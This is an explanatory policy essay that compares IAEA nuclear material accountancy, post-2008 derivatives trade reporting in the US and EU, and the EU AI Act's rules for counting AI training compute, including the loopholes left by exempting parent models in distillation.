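Inspectors can check a nuclear plant's books by weighing its plutonium, a check the railway examiners never had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, relies on this check to verify that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and accepted IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, of all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful nuclear work. Until the 1990s the IAEA dealt almost entirely with material that countries had declared, so it missed Iraq's undeclared weapons programme of the 1980s. It could account for declared material closely at most sites but only roughly at the largest plutonium plants.

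### Three reports in a fixed format

Each country has to run its own accounting system. Plant operators keep the records, and a national authority collects them and reports to the IAEA. In the United States, a plant that transfers safeguarded material must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by the close of the next working day (eCFR, *Inventory change reports*).

The basic unit of reporting is the material balance area, typically a plant or part of one, with fixed points where the operator measures what enters, leaves and remains. The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017), a model text for its agreements with individual countries, requires three reports for each area. An inventory change report records every receipt, shipment, loss or other change, batch by batch. A physical inventory listing sets out every batch the operator found at a stocktake. A material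 balance report adds up the changes since the previous stocktake and compares the result with what the operator found.

The format leaves very little to the discretion of the person filling it in. Every item has a three-digit label, such as 307 for the material balance area, 412 for the date of the change and 700 for the weight of plutonium. Weights are in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium, and in kilograms for natural uranium and thorium. A four-character code describes each batch. BQ2F, for example, means complete fuel elements, made of a dioxide, in shipping or storage containers, and not yet used in a reactor. A correction must cite the number of the original entry so that an auditor can trace the change. Operators must file a balance even for an area that had no material and no transfers, so that the IAEA can tell that the area was empty and the report isn't missing.

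Another code records the source of each weight. M means the operator has just measured the batch, T means the operator is repeating their own earlier measurement, and N or L means the figure came from another area. An inspector can therefore see how much of its inventory a plant has not weighed itself.

When nuclear material moves, the sender and the receiver both report it, and the IAEA matches the two reports. Railway auditors did much the same with waybills, but unlike a railway, the IAEA does not own the facilities at either end, which may be in different countries. Twice a year it sends governments the results and asks for any information it still needs.

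### Seals, cameras and samples

Accountancy is the basic check, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes containment and surveillance as important complements to it. Containment includes seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the inspectors' last visit. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Surveillance mostly means cameras that record what happens between visits.

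Inspectors also take their own measurements. They count and weigh items, and use instruments that estimate the amount of plutonium or uranium in a container from the radiation it gives off. For a more precise measurement, they send a small sample to a laboratory, which uses it up in the analysis. They can also test the operator's equipment by having its staff measure a reference material whose contents the IAEA already knows.

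These methods counter specific tricks listed in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. Operators could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or overstate how much they had shipped or discarded. Independent measurements and seals have a good chance of exposing any of these. But operators could also remove a little material at a time and let the loss pass as measurement error. This is harder to catch because even plants that divert nothing have some measurement error when they handle plutonium as a liquid or powder.

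### How much, and how soon

The standard agreement under the treaty set the objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agreement did not define the key terms, and an advisory group proposed numbers for them in 1977.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The table combines the IAEA's current quantities and conversion times with the detection goals given in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American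 campaign group.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
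| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal is longer than the corresponding conversion time. A country that had built and tested everything else could therefore turn stolen plutonium into bomb components before the IAEA's target date for detecting the theft, though it would still have to transport the plutonium and assemble the weapon. The quantities have also been criticized as too large. In 1994 the NRDC, an American environmental group, called for an eightfold cut, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

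### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each period the operator takes stock and works out the material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Receipts here include anything that adds to the inventory, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include anything that reduces it, such as measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the stocktake finds 590 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg.

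When the material is in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure means that someone made a mistake or an item is missing. The accounts of plants that process material in bulk never balance exactly, because powder sticks to the equipment, some plutonium goes out with waste that is hard to measure, and every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. In some years the MUF is negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

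An inspector therefore has to decide how large a MUF justifies an alarm. Suppose the measurement uncertainty at the plant above has a standard deviation of 1% of the 8,000 kg it handles in a year, or 80 kg. The IAEA's advisers wanted no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If errors follow a normal distribution, the inspector must then set the alarm at 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, because a plant with no diversion would exceed that in only one year in twenty.

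A thief who took exactly 132 kg would still have an even chance of escaping detection, because that year's errors are as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.3 standard deviations. This is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

The alarm is nearly useless for detecting a loss of 8 kg, because it would sound about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. To detect that loss with 95% probability, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03%.

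If the errors shrank in proportion to the amount handled, monthly stocktakes would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. But the plant would have to halt or clear its equipment twelve times a year, or estimate what was in the pipes. With a 5% false-alarm rate each month and independent errors, there would be a 46% chance of at least one alarm a year even if no material were missing.

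### Miller's critique

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 about Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. As Lyman recounts, Miller used the same formula and the 1% uncertainty the IAEA expected of such plants, and calculated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg to be detected. He concluded that the IAEA could not meet its goal at large plutonium plants, and thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by that goal.

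The IAEA had already allowed for this by working in practice to an "accountancy verification goal", based on the loss that the instruments at a given plant could realistically detect. Meeting a goal set this way can never show that the instruments are too weak. The IAEA left the term out of its revised criteria of 1991. Some people saw the omission as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that it also hid how poor the measurements were.

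Miller's figure covers only what accountancy can detect by itself. Someone stealing 8 kg would also have to get it past the cameras and seals, which might expose the theft even if the annual balance did not. The IAEA does not claim to give absolute assurance and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter governments. That risk is very hard to quantify at a large plant, which is one reason critics have concentrated on the balance.

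### Tokai and Thorp

Two plants at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo, tested this in practice. The first made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed an unusual amount of powder collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The Japanese state corporation that ran the plant had developed a system with American experts at Los Alamos to measure the powder inside the gloveboxes, but the results were uncertain by about 15%, or more than 10 kg of the 69 kg. Lyman explains that even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken 8 kg.

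The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, take out the powder and analyse it. The operator resisted until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington campaign group that had published Miller's paper, made the discrepancy public. The group called for the plant to close until "the integrity of safeguards is restored", according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*.

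The IAEA replied in a press release on 25 May, stressing that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1994). North Korea, then in a dispute with the IAEA over its own plutonium, accused the agency of double standards in a statement that the IAEA passed on to member states in *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994).

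The IAEA believed it knew where the plutonium was, but the Nuclear Control Institute doubted that anyone had measured it well enough to be sure. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had evidently been in the equipment, as the IAEA had assumed, but it took more than two years and a public dispute to establish this.

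The second case concerned the reprocessing plant at Tokai. *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (The Japan Times, January 2003) reported that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating in 1977. The expected amount was an estimate of the plutonium in the spent fuel when it arrived. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the total, or about 25 significant quantities.

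Two months later the government said that the true discrepancy was 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It attributed the rest of the earlier figure to liquid waste (106 kg), radioactive decay (29 kg) and the fuel's metal casings (12 kg). Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure.

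The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any of the material, and it had better grounds for saying so than in 1994. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that Japan agreed in 1996 to let inspectors take random samples of the liquid waste. Their results differed from the operator's declarations, and the IAEA told the Japanese authorities in 1998. The independent measurement had found a mistake in the operator's books, as inspection is meant to do. But the plant had been running for almost twenty years before the sampling agreement, and the public heard of the shortfall only in 2003.

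At Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, a pipe beside one of the measuring tanks leaked for months, spilling a solution that contained about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. The staff who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to notice, in March 2005, when the amount entering the plant fell too far short of the amount shipped from the reactors. Several safety instruments had failed to raise the alarm. British and European officials had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that near-real-time accounting at Thorp was "fully operational". The leak shows that accountancy can catch a loss of this size, but in this case it took about eight months, against an official goal of one month.

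Lyman's wider complaint is that the IAEA would not treat a discrepancy as a breach of the agreement, however long it lasted. The agency can report a country to its Board of Governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Governments know that this is a severe step to take over a discrepancy that may be only powder in a glovebox.

### Iraq before 1991

The inspectors had no such trouble with Iraq's declared material. During the 1980s they visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year to check reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. The fuel matched Iraq's reports, and in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found it still in place.

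Iraq was meanwhile spending heavily on a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The programme relied mainly on calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope, and Iraq was installing them in a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It had not told the IAEA about the plant or the uranium. Some of the research went on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

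The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month. It later emerged that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to seize the declared reactor fuel and extract enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Accountancy might have detected the seizure, although perhaps not in time.

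More precise measurements at Tuwaitha would have made no difference to the secret programme. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare course, traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one of the several routes by which a country might acquire a bomb, the diversion of material from declared sites. Iraq's agreement was broader. It covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, and allowed the IAEA to ask for a special inspection outside declared sites. But the IAEA had never used this power to look for an undeclared site, and it had little information about where to look.

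### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a review to find ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA could make some of the changes it identified under its existing agreements, but others required new legal powers, which it set out in 1997 in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

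A country that accepts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. Ordinary safeguards leave out the mines because they begin only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The country must also declare research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment, such as parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit places where the country has declared no material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, the main innovation is the greater authority to investigate undeclared activities.

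The IAEA also changed how it uses the information. Its analysts work out every plausible way a particular country could obtain a significant quantity, such as taking spent fuel from a declared reactor to a secret reprocessing plant. They then look for signs of each step. An unexplained purchase or a trace of enriched uranium in the wrong building can matter more to this analysis than a few kilograms of MUF.

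If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. If it has not finished this assessment, or the country has no protocol, it concludes only that the declared material remains in peaceful use. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 72 countries in 2020, and the narrower one for another 59 with a protocol and 44 without one.

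The protocol is voluntary, and even the fuller conclusion means only that the IAEA looked and found nothing. Lyman reports that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the new powers could not ensure it would discover every secret activity. Some countries face much lighter checks. In the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities. In India, Israel and Pakistan, it inspects only the items covered by particular agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

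The two kinds of check also involve a trade-off. Once the IAEA has reached the fuller conclusion about a country, it may inspect some declared plants less often. This saves money, and stolen plutonium is less useful to a government that has no secret plant to process it. Lyman objected that terrorists would need only a small amount of plutonium and no national programme, so he wanted the IAEA to improve its accounts at declared plants as well.

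### Where computing differs

Training compute has no equivalent of the closing inventory. Plutonium that leaves one store has to be somewhere else, but a chip's computation is over once the chip has performed it, and inspectors cannot inventory it afterwards. A stocktake would also miss the theft of a model's weights if the thief copied the files and left the originals in place. Inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers, much as they can with fuel assemblies. But a count gives only the most computation the chips could have performed, and finding out what they actually did requires other methods of checking a training run.

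The amount of compute that matters also changes faster, because better algorithms keep reducing how much a given model needs. Governments can argue over whether a bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium or less, but physics fixes that amount. Iraq's example applies more directly, because a developer could report every training run at one data centre accurately and train another model at a data centre the authority didn't know about.

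## Reporting derivatives trades after the 2008 crisis

The IAEA tells governments exactly how to lay out their reports. When American regulators began collecting reports on financial derivatives at the end of 2012, they specified the contents but not the layout, and more than a year later they could not use the reports to measure risk. European regulators collected two reports on each contract and often could not tell which two described the same contract.

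A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the chance that a company will default on its debts. Some derivatives are traded on exchanges, but banks arrange many others privately, or "over the counter", with customers and with each other. Many of these are swaps, in which two parties agree to exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one.

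### Who owed what to whom

Before the crisis, each bank knew its own private derivatives contracts but not the ones its trading partners had made with other firms, and no authority had a full list. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators could not quickly tell which firms would lose money on their contracts with it, or which of those firms might then fail to pay others.

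In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Pittsburgh and agreed that firms should report their over-the-counter contracts to trade repositories, companies that keep a database of contracts and give authorities access to it (Hamilton, 2009, *G-20 Calls for Broad Financial Regulatory Reform*). The leaders also wanted standardised contracts to go through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and takes on the risk that one of them won't pay. A clearing house has records of the contracts it handles, so the repositories mattered most for contracts that didn't go through one.

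Congress made reporting compulsory in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the EU did so in the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012.

### Seventy dealers and seventy formats

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) became responsible for collecting data on most swaps. Dealers began reporting on 31 December 2012. Less than three months later, Scott O'Malia, one of the agency's commissioners, told a conference that the data were unusable.

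O'Malia (2013) explained in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank* that the CFTC had told dealers what information to report without specifying a format. More than 70 dealers used the layouts and vocabulary of their own internal systems, so the same type of swap arrived in more than 70 versions. The rules also called for over 1,000 fields on each swap, many of which dealers left blank. The CFTC was receiving only thousands of swaps a day, but all its programs crashed when they loaded the files.

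O'Malia added that his staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. The Whale was a JPMorgan trader in London who had built a position of more than $150 billion in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on it, according to Finextra's *CFTC computers crashing under weight of new swaps data*.

The remark is poor evidence that staff overlooked something a dealer had reported, though it sounds as if the trades were in the files. O'Malia said in April, in *Making the CFTC's Surveillance Work* (O'Malia, 2013), that the trader had made them before the CFTC began receiving swap data. At the time the agency could see only the part of the position that had gone through a clearing house. O'Malia's prediction in April that the CFTC would need many months to improve the data before it could spot a similar position is better evidence.

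O'Malia often criticized how the CFTC had written its swap rules, but he knew first-hand what its staff could do. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of Swap Data* quotes him as saying, more than a year after reporting began, that the agency still could not use the data to measure risk in the market.

### One swap, two reports

American rules require only one party to report a swap. In the EU both parties have to report it by the next working day, each to a repository of its choice. The authorities can then check the two reports against each other, much as is done with nuclear shipments.

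Take an imaginary five-year swap between a French bank and a Dutch pension fund. The bank will pay a variable rate of interest on €50 million and the fund a fixed rate. Neither hands over the €50 million itself, which serves only to calculate the payments. Their reports might look like this:

| | Bank's report | Pension fund's report |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A | B |
| Other party | Noordkust Asset Management | Banque Rivelle |
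| Reporting party | Banque Rivelle | Noordkust Pension Fund |
| Trade number | IRS-448291 | 2019/0173 |
| Product | Fixed-floating, euro, 5 years | Interest swap |
| Amount | 50,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Value to the reporting party | +€1,200,000 (yesterday) | −€900,000 (three weeks ago) |

The bank has named the fund's investment manager, which negotiated the deal, instead of the fund itself, and each firm has used its own trade number. In a process called reconciliation, the repositories have to pair the two reports before they can compare the details, but here they find no pair. An official adding up the market would count two swaps totalling €100 million, and would not find the pension fund by searching the bank's reports.

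Even if the repositories paired the reports, the official would have two figures for what the fund owed. One party's gain on a swap is the other's loss, so the two values should be equal and opposite. The reported amounts differ by €300,000, perhaps because interest rates have moved since the fund last updated its figure, or because the firms use different methods to value a contract that has no market price.

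In 2025 the EU's repositories held about 35 million open contracts and took in 53 million new or updated records a day, so software has to match the two reports of each swap, even though anyone who saw them side by side would guess that they described the same one. A firm may also ask someone else to file its report. If the bank files both reports from the same database, they will agree even when both are wrong.

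The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories, while national authorities supervise the firms that report to them. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) looked for cases in which one firm reported contracts with another that reported none in return. Such cases involved 3.2 to 3.7 million open contracts on a given date in 2020, or 8–9% of those that both parties should have reported. Some firms had failed to report, but others had reported more than the law required, and member states disagreed about what counted as a derivative.

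Between 4 million and 11 million open contracts had valuations more than a month old. Firms had last valued some of them between 2015 and 2018, so those contracts may have ended without anyone telling the repository. At the end of 2019, 748 contracts had valuations dated 2020. A single firm could also distort the data for a whole market. For much of the summer of 2020, one firm misunderstood the rules and inflated the number of open equity contracts at its repository. ESMA concluded that reconciliation had improved but was still unsatisfactory.

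### Common codes and a common format

Regulators addressed the problem of names with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a single company, fund or other legal body. A public register links each code to the entity's official name and address. In the example above, the pension fund and its manager would have different codes. The bank could still enter the wrong one, but an official could look up the code and see the mistake.

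A unique transaction identifier does the same for the contract. One party generates the code and passes it to the other, and both use it in their reports. A unique product identifier describes the type of contract, so that "Interest swap" and "Fixed-floating, euro, 5 years" become the same entry. To follow AI models from one report to another, an authority would need similar codes for each version.

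On 29 April 2024 the EU introduced a common format for the whole reporting chain. Firms must now send their reports as XML, a type of text file with a label on each piece of information, using a template based on an international standard for financial messages. Repositories automatically reject any report that breaks the template's rules, for example by leaving a compulsory field blank. ESMA gave firms 18 months to prepare and published detailed instructions, which American dealers had lacked in 2012.

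ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025) says that repositories rejected about 20% of records when the format came in. By February 2025 the rate had fallen to between 1% and 2.5%, close to the earlier average of 1.4%. Firms also had to resubmit 12 million older contracts with extra information, and had done so for all but 2% by February. Some repositories were late delivering important functions, including the one that updates a company's identifier after a merger.

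A repository can automatically check a report's format, but this check reveals little about whether the report is true. If a bank entered €5 million instead of €50 million in the right field, its report would pass. Repositories were accepting nearly all records by early 2025, but in December 2024 about a fifth of the records ESMA tested involved two firms that disagreed about how many trades they had with each other.

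### What improved by the end of 2025

ESMA tests the data every month. The table gives the share of records with each fault, using figures from the 2024 report and ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). A "position" is a running total of several trades.

| Fault | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms report different numbers of trades | 34% | 20.5% | 10–12% |
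| The two firms report different numbers of positions | 55% | 22% | 10–12% |
| Report has no pair | about 30% | not given | 10–12% |
| Valuation missing | not given | 12.6% | about 10% |
| Valuation out of date | about 25% | 16% | below 5% |
| End date missing or implausible | about 11% | just over 10% | about 2% |

Most of these faults became much less common. The exception was missing valuations, which rose above 25% in the spring of 2025 before falling to about 10%. ESMA and the national authorities normally follow up a fault when it affects more than 5% of records, and four of the six faults were still at about twice that level. The 2025 report gives no figure for how often the details of two paired derivatives reports agree. ESMA notes that matching the details remains a challenge for securities loans, which firms report under a separate law.

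The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new format. It begins just after the changeover, when firms were still adjusting, so part of the fall is probably recovery from that disruption. The 10–12% of reports without a pair at the end of 2025 also isn't comparable with the 8–9% for 2020, because the earlier figure left out firms that had each reported some but not all of their contracts with the other.

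Supervisors also contacted 86 firms directly about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of these problems. ESMA attributes the improvement largely to this follow-up. Fines can have played only a small part, because national authorities took just two formal measures over EMIR reporting in 2024 and imposed €90,000 in fines across the EU.

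Authorities have found many uses for the data despite its faults. During the energy crisis of 2022–23, national supervisors used it to monitor derivatives markets almost daily. ESMA has used it to decide which contracts trade often enough for their prices to be made public. But the European Central Bank's financial stability staff still regard its quality as a significant obstacle. Firms complain about the cost of reporting, and ESMA has been studying whether they could report a trade once instead of separately under several laws.

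### Archegos

The authorities' next big surprise in the derivatives market came in March 2021, when Archegos Capital Management, an American family office (a firm that invests a wealthy family's money), could not pay what it owed several banks. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

Archegos had used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client if the price of a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client puts down only a deposit. With a 20% deposit, a client with €100 million can take on the gains and losses of €500 million of shares. Credit Suisse had let Archegos's average deposit fall to 7.5% in 2019, and at that rate the same €100 million is enough for more than €1.3 billion of shares. The banks usually bought the shares to cover themselves. Because Archegos did not own those shares, it did not have to disclose a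 large stake in the companies, and each bank could see only its own contracts with Archegos. When the prices fell, the banks sold the same shares at the same time, which pushed the prices down further.

In ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), two analysts checked the European reports to see whether anyone could have noticed Archegos's growing exposure. They found that Archegos had hundreds of trades with eight EU counterparties belonging to six banking groups. Its exposure through these counterparties rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021, and five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. The analysts could reconstruct this from data that predated the common format, but they already knew which firm to look for.

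They also had only some of the data. Most of the trades in the European data had gone through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. In the United States, firms did not have to report this type of swap until November 2021, and family offices were exempt from the reports that hedge funds file about themselves. A week before the collapse, the EU data showed Archegos exposed to just over 3% of the tradable shares in one company. American regulators later alleged that by the end of March its shares and swaps together covered more than half the shares in each of five companies.

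A common format and a single identifier for Archegos would have made the European, British and American contracts much quicker to add up, but no authority had all three sets of data. Even within the EU, many authorities can see only part of what the repositories hold. A national supervisor sees data on the firms and markets it oversees, and a central bank mainly sees data on contracts involving its own currency or government debt. *Risk.net*'s *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* argues that spotting such risks requires access to derivatives data across borders.

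Even a supervisor who had seen the reports on the whole of Archegos would have had only a few weeks to act. The banks could have demanded larger deposits, but as *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* points out, only supervisors could see those reports. ESMA's analysts thought that even an extra deposit for concentrated positions might have been too small unless each bank knew what Archegos had agreed with the other banks.

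## Counting training compute under the EU AI Act

The EU identifies the most powerful AI models mainly by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. Developers calculate the total themselves, using rules the Commission published in July 2025. These rules settle many points on which developers might otherwise have differed, but they leave out some of the computing that makes recent models capable.

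### Two thresholds

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no practical test for recognising one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

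The Commission treats the threshold of 10²³ FLOP as an indication only. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech is well above it but can do only one thing, so it is not general-purpose. An unusually versatile model could count as general-purpose even if it is below the threshold. The Commission chose the figure by looking at widely used models with about a billion parameters. It had first proposed a lower figure, based partly on research models trained by universities and non-profit groups, but then decided that such models were not typical of those the Act should cover.

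The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

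A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute or learning that it will. Large training runs are planned well ahead, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run begins. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must still keep counting for as long as it works on the model. Further training after release adds to the same total and can push a model over the threshold. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it.

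The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it. It must prove this and carry out the extra duties while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added to the model, because the Commission reasons that the underlying risk is still there.

### Two formulas

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate compute. The first starts from the hardware:

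C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved (utilisation). Chips never run at peak speed for long because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second when it runs at 40% of peak. At that rate, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. At 30% of peak, it would take 39 days.

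The second formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter to train on each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

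The Commission applies this formula to a real language model that it calls Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is just below the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission's Model C has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A rule based on size alone would have ranked the two models in the opposite order. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

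The shortcut works only for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula would overstate their compute if P were the total number of parameters. Their developers can instead count the operations needed to process one piece of training data and multiply that by the number of times the model processes a piece during training.

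### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which compute to include. For the lower threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's weights. For the higher threshold, a developer generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

A developer must count the compute it uses to generate synthetic training data, including data it discards. If it uses a model to write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. It need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. If it merges the weights of several models into a new one, it must include the compute used to train them.

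Two of the exceptions cover work that now contributes a lot to a model's abilities. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a process called distillation, it can leave out the compute used to train the parent. It can also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning so that it learns to produce answers that score well.

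The table compares the Commission's rules with two earlier proposals. The first is a 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The second is *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), written partly in response to the first. They argue that the Forum's rules would let developers keep substantial parts of their work out of regulators' sight.

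| Compute used for | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Counted | Not addressed | Counted |
| Weights merged into the model | Counted | Counted if the developer then trains the parts together | Counted unless free and open |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Left out | Not addressed | Counted |
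| Training reward models | Left out | Not addressed | Counted |
| Evaluations | Left out | Not addressed | Counted unless they serve only to reduce risks to society |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Left out | Counted |

The Commission agrees with the companies on the last two rows, but it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which their brief does not mention. Some of its exceptions are easy to defend. Evaluations do not make a model more capable, and counting them would give developers near the threshold a reason to test less. Failed experiments may teach the staff something, but nobody can say how much of what they learned ended up in the finished model.

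The exception for parent models is harder to defend. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses this model to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Including the parent's training would make the total about ten times as large.

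If the developer also sells the parent model in the EU, it has to notify the Commission about the parent. But if it keeps the parent for its own use, it could release a model that gets much of its ability from a very large training run without reporting that run in any notification. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to move work into the uncounted stage.

Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported spending less than $6 million to develop its model DeepSeek-V3. The figure excluded the development of R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. They propose that developers count everything they spend on a project, even if the finished model didn't strictly need it. They would also add a separate threshold for money to limit evasion, because a developer could pay people to write its training data instead of having a model generate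 it, which would cut the compute but raise the cost.

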